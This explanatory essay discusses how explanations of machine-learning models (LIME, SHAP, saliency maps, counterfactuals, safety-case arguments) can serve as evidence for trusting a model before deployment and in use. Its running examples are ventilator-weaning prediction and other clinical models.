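# Explanations as evidence for trusting an AI model, before deployment and in operation

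## What is being explained, and when?

Explainable AI is the field that develops methods for explaining how AI models arrive at their outputs. These models range from small programs for a single medical task to large language models, which generate text. People ask for explanations for many reasons, and a common one is to decide whether to rely on the model. Before deployment, someone decides whether the model should be used at all. Once it is in operation, other people decide whether to act on each output.

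In intensive care, a mechanical ventilator breathes for patients who cannot do so alone, and staff have to judge when to take each patient off it, a step called weaning. *Machine learning models predicting extubation success in mechanically ventilated patients* (Bakos, Szabó and colleagues, 2026) associates failed or delayed removal of the breathing tube with pneumonia, longer hospital stays and more deaths. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network trained on the records of 1,839 admissions to predict whether a patient will be ready for weaning in the next hour.

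A regulator deciding whether to let hospitals use that network wants to know what it relies on across all patients, including whether age, gender or ethnicity affects its output. A clinician at the bedside has one patient and one output, "ready", and has to decide whether to act on it. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, a review of the field, describes such models as complementing clinical judgement rather than replacing it, so the decision remains hers. She wants to know which of this patient's readings produced the output, perhaps because she has noticed something that isn't among the network's inputs.

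For now the regulator's question comes first. Bakos and colleagues reviewed 26 studies covering 76 models and found that only five of the studies had tested a model on outside data. They concluded that the models were not ready for routine use. Their search ended in November 2024, and newer work has made a little progress. In *Machine learning-driven prediction model for successful weaning of patients from mechanical ventilation*, Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested their model on 402 additional patients, though these came from another intensive care unit of the same Shanghai hospital.

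### Terms

Here, a *model* is a program that gets its behaviour from data. Developers train it on many examples, measure how often it errs, adjust it and try again until they are satisfied with its performance. A *prediction* is any single output of a model. McDermid and colleagues use the word for classifications, recommendations and decisions, so a driverless car's decision to stop at a red light counts as a prediction even though it isn't a forecast.

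*Assurance* is justified confidence that a system behaves as intended where people use it. For conventional safety-critical software, such as the software in aircraft, much of the justification comes from how engineers define safety requirements, refine them at each stage and verify the system against them. McDermid and colleagues point out that models trained on data have a very different life cycle, full of trial and revision, and that the standards at the time gave no basis for assuring them. They look to explanations for some of the evidence needed for assurance.

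A *general explanation* ("global" in the technical literature) is an account of how a model behaves across its inputs. Qiu and colleagues give one for their weaning model by ranking its features (the pieces of information it takes in) in order of overall influence, with creatinine, lactate and level of consciousness at the top. A *specific explanation* ("local") is an account of why the model produced a particular output. A clinician cannot tell from the ranking whether creatinine had much influence on the output for her patient.

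Many explanations take the form of a *feature attribution*, which gives each feature a score for its influence on an output. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the average patient has a predicted risk of 10% and one patient has a predicted risk of 15%. The scores might be +2 percentage points for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medication, which add up to the 5-point difference. The method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, treating the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. The computation needed for an exact division grows exponentially with the number of features, so in practice software approximates it.

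Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had earlier taken another route with a method called LIME. To explain one prediction, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and the weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

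L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the original model, L measures how badly *g* imitates *f*, π sets how much each copy counts according to its closeness to the original, and Ω penalises a *g* too complicated for a person to read. The imitation only has to hold near the one input. Ribeiro and colleagues are explicit that features which matter there may not matter for the model overall, and vice versa.

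A *counterfactual explanation* shows a small change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduced the idea for machine-learning models. For a patient on a ventilator, the explanation might be that the model would have predicted "ready" if the breathing rate had been lower and everything else the same. McDermid and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals could indicate which changes in a patient's condition or treatment would allow a discharge from hospital. Without further evidence, that seems to be medical overreach, because a change that flips the model's output might not make the patient well. Padmanabhan and colleagues give the reason in their own setting, where explanations of a purely predictive model describe associations that the model has learned, which need not be causes.

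### Scope, time and purpose

McDermid and colleagues sort explanations by scope and time. An explanation can cover one prediction or the model as a whole, and it can come before the prediction, at the same moment, or after it. They also identify six purposes for which people want explanations, based on their experience of working with developers, industry and regulators.

*Clarity* underlies the other five purposes, since nobody can use an explanation without understanding something from it. *Compliance* means showing that a system meets law, regulation or good practice. It can require a general explanation of whether the system is fit for its purpose, or a specific one after the event, when somebody is owed information about a single output. The regulator and the clinician share the purpose of *confidence*. *Consent and control* covers a person who wants to understand a recommendation before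 agreeing to it, or a driver who must understand why an automated car is handing back control. Such people mostly need a specific explanation at the moment of the prediction. Someone who wants to *challenge* a prediction needs a specific explanation afterwards. *Continual improvement*, the work of developers and accident investigators, uses both general and specific explanations.

McDermid and colleagues say that, before deployment, general explanations "may inform degrees of confidence in the range of a model's predictions". When an expert uses the system to inform a decision, the confidence at issue is in a single prediction, and they hold that a specific explanation, delivered with that prediction, "will be required" for deciding whether to act on it. The second claim is worded more firmly than the first, but the paper offers no experiment to support the difference. It calls the pairing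 of purposes with explanations a hypothesis and asks for empirical study of it.

They then tabulate what different people need. The entries for the regulator and the expert user, such as a clinician, compare as follows.

| | Regulator | Expert user |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Approving a system | Using a prediction to support a decision |
| Purpose | Confidence, compliance | Confidence, consent and control, challenge |
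| Timing | Before deployment | Same time as the decision |
| Explanation of the data | General | Specific and general |
| Explanation of the model | General | General |
| Explanation of the prediction | Not applicable | Specific |

The table does not follow the division by stage exactly, because it lists general explanations as well as specific ones for the expert user. For example, McDermid and colleagues suggest permutation feature importance for this user, which shuffles the values of one feature across the dataset and measures how much the model's performance drops. The ventilator example also gives the clinician a general ranking of features to support confidence.

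A regulator who asks only for "general" explanations may still end up looking at single cases. For explaining the model as a whole, McDermid and colleagues list interpretable models (those simple enough to read directly, such as small decision trees), adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make the model err) and influential instances (training records that strongly shaped the model). The last two concern individual cases, and elsewhere in the paper the same authors class methods of this type as normally local. They also write that both are most useful during training and explain less directly than feature attributions do.

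### Two earlier versions of the distinction

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished two kinds of trust. A user trusts a prediction if she trusts it enough to act on it, and she trusts a model if she expects it to behave reasonably once deployed. They illustrate the first kind with a doctor who sees a prediction of flu and the symptoms behind it. Sneezing and headache count in favour of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu and accept or reject the prediction.

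For trust in the model, Ribeiro and colleagues show the user several specific explanations, because one explained prediction, they write, is "not sufficient" for judging the whole model. A person has patience for only so many, so an algorithm picks a small set that covers as many of the influential features as possible without repetition. A general explanation can therefore be a collection of specific ones, and its worth then depends on which ones are chosen. Their definitions of trust concern what a user does or expects and leave open whether she is right to, whereas assurance, as defined above, requires that she have good grounds.

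In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, a paper on European data protection law, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) distinguish explanations of *system functionality* (the logic, significance and expected consequences of a system) from explanations of *specific decisions* (the reasons and individual circumstances behind one outcome). Separately, they distinguish explanations given before a decision (*ex ante*) from those given after it (*ex post*).

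Wachter and colleagues use credit scoring as their example. Before any decision, a provider can tell an applicant what types of data the system considers, what the score is for and how lenders may use it. After the decision, the provider can also tell her which data counted in her case and with what weight. Wachter and colleagues conclude that an ex ante explanation can logically address only system functionality, because the reasons for a decision do not exist until the system has made it. They allow one exception, which is that if the model is simple and the provider discloses it in full, an applicant can in principle work out in advance how it will treat her.

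This division has no separate category for an explanation that arrives together with the prediction, so it would count as ex post, as would one that a lawyer obtains a year later. The difference is large for the clinician because only an explanation that arrives before she acts can change what she does. McDermid and colleagues include a middle value for time that covers this case, which probably makes their scheme more useful for decisions at the bedside. Wachter and colleagues had less need of it because they were asking what information the law gives to people affected by a decision.

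### Scope and time are separate

General and specific explanations both occur before deployment as well as after it. This is easy to miss because "before" does not always refer to the same event. Wachter and colleagues measure time from a decision, whereas a regulator measures it from deployment. McDermid and colleagues use both, defining time relative to the prediction but giving the regulator's timing as "pre-deployment". A prediction can be explained only after the model has made it, but developers run a model on thousands of test cases before any hospital receives it, and anyone with access can explain those predictions one by one.

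| | Before release | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| General explanation | A regulator studies which features most influence the weaning model across patients | A lawyer examines whether a model in use shows a systematic bias |
| Specific explanation | A developer investigates why the model misjudged one test patient | A clinician asks why the model predicts "ready" for this patient |

An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues belongs in the lower left cell because explanations of individual predictions informed a judgement about the whole model, when no user was waiting to act on the predictions. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its test predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier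 to work in the real world. After they saw which parts of each image had counted towards the prediction, three did. The number who mentioned snow as a feature the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered both times and there was no comparison group, so a second look may account for some of the change. Few real flaws are also as easy to recognise as snow.

Practical guidance also allows for this. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, Ward expects developers to need mainly general explanations, but also some specific ones to understand edge cases. In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Gigiu (2025), an independent researcher, proposes that developers of clinical software in England use specific explanations before release to check a model's reasoning against clinical expectations. After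 release, whoever monitors the model would watch both general and specific explanations for drift. Gigiu illustrates the proposal with a simulated warning system for sepsis.

General explanations get less attention once a model is in operation, though they can easily be needed then. A clinician who knows which measurements the weaning model relies on most has a reason to double-check them before acting on its output. McDermid and colleagues observe that when one patient or loan applicant contests a prediction, the courts may want to know about more than that person's case, because a systematic bias in the model can be hard to see in any single prediction.

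## When does an explanation count as evidence?

Creatinine, a blood measurement that reflects kidney function, is at the top of Qiu and colleagues' ranking. The ranking may be good evidence that their weaning model relies heavily on creatinine, but it is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Inferring safety from the ranking requires further premises, including that the ranking is accurate and that creatinine is a sound thing to rely on. Safety engineers have an established way of writing down such premises so that other people can challenge them.

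### Assurance cases

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in its context of use. The *claim* is what the writer wants a reviewer to accept, for example that a weaning model does not disadvantage patients of any ethnicity. The *evidence* is what the writer offers in support, such as test results, a hazard analysis or an explanation of the model. The *argument* is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, and the *context* is the set of conditions in which the claim is supposed to hold. Good results from adult patients support a claim about adults, but they give little support to a claim whose context includes children.

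Engineers often draw the case as a diagram in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Each claim is a *goal*, drawn as a rectangle. A *strategy*, drawn as a parallelogram below a goal, states how the writer will argue for that goal, usually by splitting it into smaller ones. The writer keeps splitting goals until evidence can support each one directly. A reference to that evidence is a *solution*, drawn as a circle. Context goes in a rounded box to the side. A solid arrowhead means "supported by" and a hollow one means "in context of".

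For example, the strategy for the ethnicity goal might be to argue separately about the model's direct inputs and about inputs that correlate with ethnicity, with a smaller goal and a solution for each. The diagram adds no evidence, but it makes it easier to see which goals have no support.

Explanations are used in a safety case because engineers often have no complete statement of requirements against which to verify a model trained on data. Jia and colleagues suggest that explanations can then help to *validate* the model directly (to check that it does what people need) by showing that its predictions rest on valid clinical factors. They use explanations this way in a safety case for ventilator weaning, and conclude that explanation methods are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety".

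### Right method, right context, right format

In that safety case, the explanations are evidence for a claim about the system. An assurance case can also claim that the explanations themselves are good enough for their purpose. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a reusable argument for such claims. Its top goal is that the {ML model} is sufficiently {interpretable} in the intended {context}, where the developer fills in the terms in braces. The model may be one network or the whole system around it. "Interpretable" may mean *transparent*, so that a person can follow how the system works, or *explainable*, so that a later analysis can show why it produced its outputs.

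Three goals support the top one. The *right method* goal has two parts. First, the method must give the type of explanation the claim requires. A claim about investigating accidents, for example, requires specific explanations rather than a general ranking. Second, the method must be faithful enough to the model. Ward and Habli warn that explanations which closely imitate a model can still mislead. They do not capture causal relationships, several very different ones may fit the model equally well, and a small change in the input can alter them greatly.

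The *right context* goal covers time, setting and audience. A diagnostic system may have to give clinicians an explanation with every prediction, whereas a driverless car may need to give one only after an incident. The setting matters because explanations that engineers can produce don't help a doctor who can't get them in the clinic. The explanation must also reach the people it is meant for. The *right format* goal requires that the audience can understand the explanation and find it relevant. An explanation must meet all three goals, so a faithful and readable one still fails if it comes too late.

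Ward and Habli expect developers to issue several versions of the safety argument as the model develops, and they match each version to a need for explanations:

| Version of the safety argument | Stage of the model's life | Explanations needed | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | Managing the data | General and specific | Identify weaknesses in the data |
| Interim 1 | Training the model | General | Help to design the model |
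| Interim 2 | Verifying the model | General and specific | Identify weaknesses in the model |
| Operational | Deployment | Specific | Understand decisions |

The last row is too narrow, because clinicians and courts can need general explanations of a model already in use. The stages also form a cycle, so a flaw found late can change the data or design in the next round, and the safety argument would change too.

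### An example from eye clinics

Ward and Habli apply their pattern to a DeepMind system that uses two neural networks to diagnose retinal disease. The first network turns a scan of the eye into a *segmentation map*, which marks each type of tissue. The second uses the map to produce a diagnosis and a referral, with confidence levels.

For this system, "interpretable" means that the logic of the whole is transparent, although nobody has interpreted either of its networks. Clinicians in the retinal clinic get the tissue map alongside each diagnosis. The argument for the method is that the system works in the same order as clinicians normally do, mapping the tissue and then diagnosing, and the argument for the format is that clinicians already understand such maps.

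The map is good evidence for some claims. A clinician can compare it with the scan, and if the first network has mislabelled an area, she has a reason to doubt the diagnosis. If the map is right, she still doesn't know why the second network reached that diagnosis from it, and the network could be relying on a shortcut. Ward and Habli call the method "clearly" faithful, arguing that the interpretation of the system's logic is that logic itself. This is true only of the two-step structure, not of what happens inside either step. The solutions at the bottom of their diagram are the map and the structure of the system, so only the design supports the goal that clinicians can understand the system's decisions. A study showing that clinicians catch errors with the map would support that goal much better.

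### Faithfulness and persuasiveness

An explanation can satisfy its audience without being accurate. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish *faithfulness*, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from *plausibility*, how convincing people find it, which other researchers call persuasiveness. A text generator trained on explanations written by people may produce very convincing ones with no guarantee that they describe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation she takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here.

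Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking explanations and therefore make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better performance by users does not show that explanations are faithful. The example also shows why a case for trusting a model has to state which claim an explanation supports, since this highlighting is useful evidence that a given output is correct but no evidence of which words the model used.

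Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody should test faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations, because raters who could recognise a true account of the model would already understand it and wouldn't need the explanation. One alternative is *erasure*, in which a researcher deletes the words that the explanation rates as most important and checks whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to pass every such test, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They propose judging faithfulness by degree instead, perhaps for a particular task or region of inputs, which fits Ward and Habli's requirement that a method be faithful enough.

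They want the same testing for designs that seem interpretable by construction. Many researchers regarded attention weights, which set how much a network draws on each part of its input, as inherently interpretable until experiments cast doubt on this. The case for the retinal system is stronger because its second network does receive the map as input, but its developers still have to support the claim that it is transparent.

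### Randomising the model

A *saliency map* is a feature attribution for an image, which highlights the pixels that mattered most for the output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights (the numbers it had learned) with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back towards the input, and recomputed the map at each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large network. A fully randomised network has lost everything it learned, so a map that reflects the learning should look very different by the end.

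In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. The network did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those from a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed both tests. GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer, also passed. Guided backpropagation, which traces influence back through the network and discards the negative part, failed, and so did a method that combines it with GradCAM. Their maps hardly changed no matter how many weights the researchers randomised.

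Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps, but the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the output, almost immediately lost any relation to the original signs. Both methods multiply the image by something like a gradient, so its outline can remain visible in the result. Adebayo and colleagues found that a simple edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

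Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that an explanation should depend on the model's weights, but show that a method can pass or fail this test for other reasons. Maps of pure noise score extremely well because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Randomising only the top layers also leaves the lower ones intact, and if those already ignore the surface of a lake, a faithful map should ignore it both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues instead covered parts of the image and observed the model's output, guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes on specially designed tasks.

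More recent work mostly treats randomisation as one check among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary diagnostic and cites these objections. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, calls randomisation necessary but not sufficient. Binder and colleagues' findings suggest that even "necessary" is too strong for the version that randomises only the top layers.

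*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which concerns models of weather and other Earth systems, improves the comparison by randomising all the weights at once, five times, and comparing the randomised models' explanations with each other as well as with the trained model's. The trained model's explanations resembled the random ones less than the random ones resembled each other. This is better evidence that training affected the explanations than a low similarity score alone. The paper also compares each set of explanations with the input, to check whether they merely reproduce it.

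The same idea has been applied to language models. A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, in the hope that each matches a recognisable concept. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this tool to language models and to copies with random weights. A standard score for how well a written description fits a component was often similar for both. However, components in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few.

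In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoders without changing the model. The partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running any explanation method on randomised models too, and reporting a finding only if it stands out from those results. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found apparent signs of social emotion. Twenty randomised copies of a model are enough to reach the conventional 5% significance level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21. The paper calls this test "a low bar" because several incompatible explanations may all pass it.

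### How far should a clean result change a belief?

Someone approving a model needs to know how often a method raises an alarm when a fault is present, and how often it raises one when there is none. Invented numbers make the point. Suppose that 10% of models of some type rely on a shortcut, and that an explanation method flags 60% of the models that have one and 20% of those that don't. Among 1,000 models the results would be:

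| | Shortcut | No shortcut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Clean | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 760 models with a clean result, 40 have a shortcut, so a clean result roughly halves the probability of a shortcut, from 10% to 5.3%. A flag raises it to 25% (60 out of 240). Since three in four flags are false alarms, a flag is a good reason to investigate a model but a poor one to reject it outright.

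Now take a method that flags 20% of both kinds. It gives a clean result to 80 models with a shortcut and 720 without, and 80 out of 800 is 10%, exactly where the reviewer started. This method may produce beautiful pictures that every clinician on the panel finds convincing, and its clean results are still worth nothing as evidence about shortcuts. The general rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is

odds of a shortcut after a clean result = odds before × P(clean | shortcut) / P(clean | no shortcut)

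where P(clean | shortcut) is the probability of a clean result for a model that has a shortcut. For the better method the ratio is 0.4/0.8, or one half. For the useless one it is 0.8/0.8, or 1. A method whose output does not depend on what the model has learned will have a ratio of 1 for any question about what the model has learned, which is the failure that randomisation tests look for. Passing them shows at most that the ratio might differ from 1.

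The answer also depends on how likely a shortcut seemed before the test. A reviewer who put the chance at 50% would still put it at 33% after a clean result from the better method. A developer can't keep halving the odds by running the method again. If the method missed the shortcut because it cannot show a blurred background, it will probably miss the shortcut on the next hundred images too.

Estimating these rates requires models whose faults are already known, so researchers plant the faults. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital's tag to the X-rays of one age group. They counted a model as relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays made the model assign more than 85% of them to that group. Feature attributions could reveal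 a visible tag when the researchers knew what to look for. But when they used only X-rays without the tag, as somebody unaware of the problem might, no method they tried could conclusively distinguish the faulty models from the normal ones. Feature attributions were also prone to highlighting the tag in models that did not rely on it.

The same team then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. None of the three types of explanation tested helped people detect shortcuts if they had not heard that there might be any. Only one type helped those who had, and only when the shortcuts were visible. Ribeiro and colleagues' students did much better at identifying the snow behind the wolves as a shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives more reason to hope that some methods can detect unknown shortcuts.

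*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports rates of the kind the formula needs, though for single predictions instead of whole models. It tests a method on classifiers that take both images and text. At the stricter threshold, the method flagged every planted image shortcut and 73.8% of the planted text shortcuts, with no false alarms. At the looser threshold, it flagged 81.0% of the text shortcuts, with false alarms on 4.4% of normal inputs in one dataset and 6.7% in the other. If the rates at the looser threshold held in practice, a clean result would lower a 10% probability of a text shortcut to about 2%. But each test group began with only 10 or 15 inputs, so the rates are rough, and real shortcuts may be harder to find than planted ones.

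### Explanation and justification

Suppose the hand X-ray model puts a patient in the youngest group, and a faithful explanation attributes this to the hospital's tag. The explanation is causal, because the output would have been different without the tag, but it gives nobody a reason to accept the output. An explanation that pointed to bone growth would have the same form, and the explanation method would not distinguish between the two. Somebody has to know about bones to recognize that bone growth is a good reason and the tag is a bad one. As Adebayo and colleagues put it in the 2022 paper, "Domain expertise is ultimately required" to decide that a signal is spurious.

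A *justification* gives reasons why it is right to accept an output or use a model. A faithful explanation, by contrast, describes how the model reached its decision and need not give correct arguments for solving the task, according to a definition by Camburu quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023). People often explain and justify at the same time, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists justification and persuasion among the purposes of human explanation. A doctor who explains a referral to a colleague is usually defending it as well, and it is easy to read a saliency map as a defense of the model's output.

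GSN makes it harder to confuse them. The goal that a hospital may rely on a weaning model could be split into three smaller goals. The first is that the model gives heavy weight to lactate, and an explanation could be the solution under it. The second is that lactate is a sound basis for this judgement, which requires clinical evidence. The third is that the model errs rarely enough in this hospital, which requires testing, and somebody must still decide how many errors are acceptable. The explanation supports only the first goal. A complete, faithful explanation of the hand X-ray model would be a good reason to reject it. A hospital could also have good grounds for using a model that nobody can explain, if careful trials had shown that patients did better with it.

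## What can a general explanation show before a predictive model is deployed?

Before a hospital relies on a weaning model, the model's developers can run it on thousands of past records and study how it handles them, to support a claim such as "the model gives heavy weight to lactate". There are four main ways to do this, and each can mislead in a different way.

### Routes to a general explanation

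The most direct is to build a model that people can read. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

where *p* is the predicted probability, each *x* is a feature and each *b* is a weight. Raising *x*₁ by one unit multiplies the odds by e to the power *b*₁, so a weight of 0.7 roughly doubles them, and it does so for every patient. The weights are the model, so nobody has to ask whether the explanation is faithful. Small decision trees and short lists of rules are readable in a similar way. McDermid and colleagues warn that weights give a crude ranking of the features, and only if the features have similar scales. Jia and colleagues add that even a simple model becomes hard to interpret once it has more features than a person can grasp.

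When a model is too complex to read, developers can train a readable *surrogate* to imitate it. They run the complex model on many inputs and fit a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, to its predictions instead of to the real outcomes. LIME does this around a single input, but a general surrogate has to match the model across all inputs. Suppose the tree agrees with the weaning model for 95% of patients. If the other 5% are mostly people with a rare lung condition, the tree will mislead a reviewer about how the model makes predictions for them.

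Permutation importance measures how much a model's performance drops when one feature is shuffled. It needs no second model, but it can understate the importance of features that carry the same information. Jia and colleagues' weaning network takes in systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure. When only one of them is shuffled, the network can recover much of the information from the other two, so all three may look unimportant even if the network relies heavily on blood pressure. Padmanabhan and colleagues note that importance scores also don't show whether high values of a feature raise or lower the risk, or at what values the feature begins to matter.

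Padmanabhan and colleagues use a heart disease dataset of 1,189 records as an example. They ranked the features for a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) and for a logistic regression. Chest pain and the slope of one part of the heart trace ranked high in both models. They take this as a sign of consistency within the dataset, but warn that it doesn't show how well either model would do on new patients. Two models trained on the same records would also agree if both had learned the same shortcut.

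The remaining way to produce a general explanation is to combine many specific ones. Developers can average the scores for each feature, plot every patient's score as a dot, or group similar explanations. McDermid and colleagues observe that most methods for explaining complex models produce specific explanations, which makes this approach common in practice.

### The weaning networks

McDermid and colleagues trained two neural networks to predict readiness for weaning. The networks performed almost equally well when tested on 231 admissions. A convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in its input, was right 86.5% of the time, and another deep network was right 87.1% of the time. Both had an AUC-ROC of 0.93 to 0.94. AUC-ROC is the probability that a model correctly ranks two random cases, one from each class, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

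They then applied DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method. It compares the activity inside a network for a given patient with the activity for a reference input, and divides the difference among the features. Ethnicity, gender and age had almost no importance in the convolutional network, while age and gender had more in the other network. The convolutional network also gave more weight to things a clinician would normally consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths and the ventilator's mode.

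A regulator who saw only the accuracies would have had no reason to ask about gender. McDermid and colleagues do not conclude that the convolutional network is less biased, because making a model blind to a protected characteristic rarely removes the risk of bias and can make it worse.

DeepLIFT scores one case at a time, and McDermid and colleagues do not state how they combined those scores into one bar per feature. In a separate study using DeepLIFT, Jia and colleagues averaged the scores over the whole dataset. If the averaged scores kept their signs, influences in opposite directions would cancel. The scores also depend on the reference input. Jia and colleagues used a reference with every feature at its lowest value in the dataset, and DeepLIFT gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its reference value. If the records code one gender as 0 and the other as 1, everybody coded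 0 gets a zero for gender however the network uses it. A low average is therefore rather weak evidence that gender has no influence. Switching the recorded gender and counting how many predictions change would test the claim more directly.

Jia and colleagues' study reports its own comparison of models, on data from the same public intensive care database:

| Model | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 0.923 |
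| Logistic regression | 0.827 |
| Support vector machine | 0.826 |
| Decision tree | 0.808 |
| Artificial neural network | 0.784 |
| Random forest | 0.748 |

They chose the convolutional network, which misranks 7.7% of pairs of cases, compared with 17.3% for logistic regression. They then used explanations at three points in the network's development.

**Training data.** For some patients, staff had to put the breathing tube back within 48 hours of removing it. They may have removed it too early in some of these cases, so a network trained on them could learn to predict "ready" too soon. Jia and colleagues trained one network with these patients and one without, and their accuracy was almost the same. But for one test patient who needed to stay on the ventilator, the network trained without these patients predicted correctly, while the other predicted "ready".

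To find out why, they used influence functions, which estimate how the error on a test case would change if one training case counted slightly more:

influence of *z* on *t* = −∇L(*t*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Here *z* is the training case, *t* is the test case, and ∇L is the direction of change in the network's weights that would increase the error on a case fastest. H describes how the total error curves around the current weights. Three of the 15 most harmful training cases were failed extubations, and among the most influential failed extubations, more were harmful than helpful. Jia and colleagues therefore left the failed extubations out.

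This does not strongly support a decision about the whole training set. The evidence comes from one test case, chosen because the two networks disagreed about it. Three out of 15 is also only striking if failures were rare in the training data. Counting how often each network called patients ready too soon would have addressed the worry directly.

The five highest-ranked features were a scale of sedation and alertness, the proportion of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Jia and colleagues compared the ranking with a published weaning checklist and consulted clinicians, and found that it matched expectations. But clinicians set the ventilator's mode and may change it as they begin to wean a patient. A network that relies on the mode could partly be detecting a decision staff have already made, and the ranking would still look clinically sensible.

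**Robustness.** A prediction is robust if small changes to the input don't alter it. Jia and colleagues propose measuring this by the distance from a patient's record to a counterfactual, a version of the record changed enough to flip the prediction. The greater the distance, the harder the model is to fool. They suggest using Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared changes) and basing the score on many records.

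Jia and colleagues demonstrate the idea on one patient, a 78-year-old woman for whom the network's output was 0.93. An output above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. A program found three counterfactuals, altered versions of her record that the network would classify as ready to come off the ventilator. Each changed at least five of the 25 features, and all three included a different ventilator mode and a successful breathing trial. Jia and colleagues conclude that the prediction is robust for this patient, but say that one patient cannot show that the model is robust. The program may also have missed a counterfactual closer to her actual record, so the closest one it found gives only an upper limit on how much change is needed to flip the prediction. Formal verification, which they mention as a complementary method, can sometimes prove that there is no closer one.

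Their safety argument brings this evidence together under the claim that the network meets its safety requirement, which is that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely":

| Goal | Evidence | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| The data are suitable | None yet | Undeveloped |
| The choice of algorithm weighs performance against explainability | Comparison of six models | Complete |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influential training cases | Partial |
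| The software is correct and reliable | None yet | Undeveloped |
| The model performs well | Comparison of six models | Complete |
| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Partial |
| The model's predictions have a valid clinical basis | Feature ranking, literature, clinicians | Complete |

Even a "complete" goal can leave something unproven. The network outperformed five other models, but that doesn't show that it makes few enough errors, and the requirement sets no limit on errors. Jia and colleagues do not claim that their evidence justifies deployment, and they expect clinical trials will often be necessary.

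### Asthma and a watermark

The best-known shortcut in medical prediction comes from work by Caruana and colleagues (2015) on pneumonia. As Padmanabhan and colleagues recount it, a model had learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of complications. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated these patients aggressively, which lowered their risk. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care might have withheld that care from patients with asthma, whose good results depended on it. Padmanabhan and colleagues call the model a black box, but in the usual account people found the pattern in readable rules. Either way, they needed medical knowledge to see that the pattern was dangerous.

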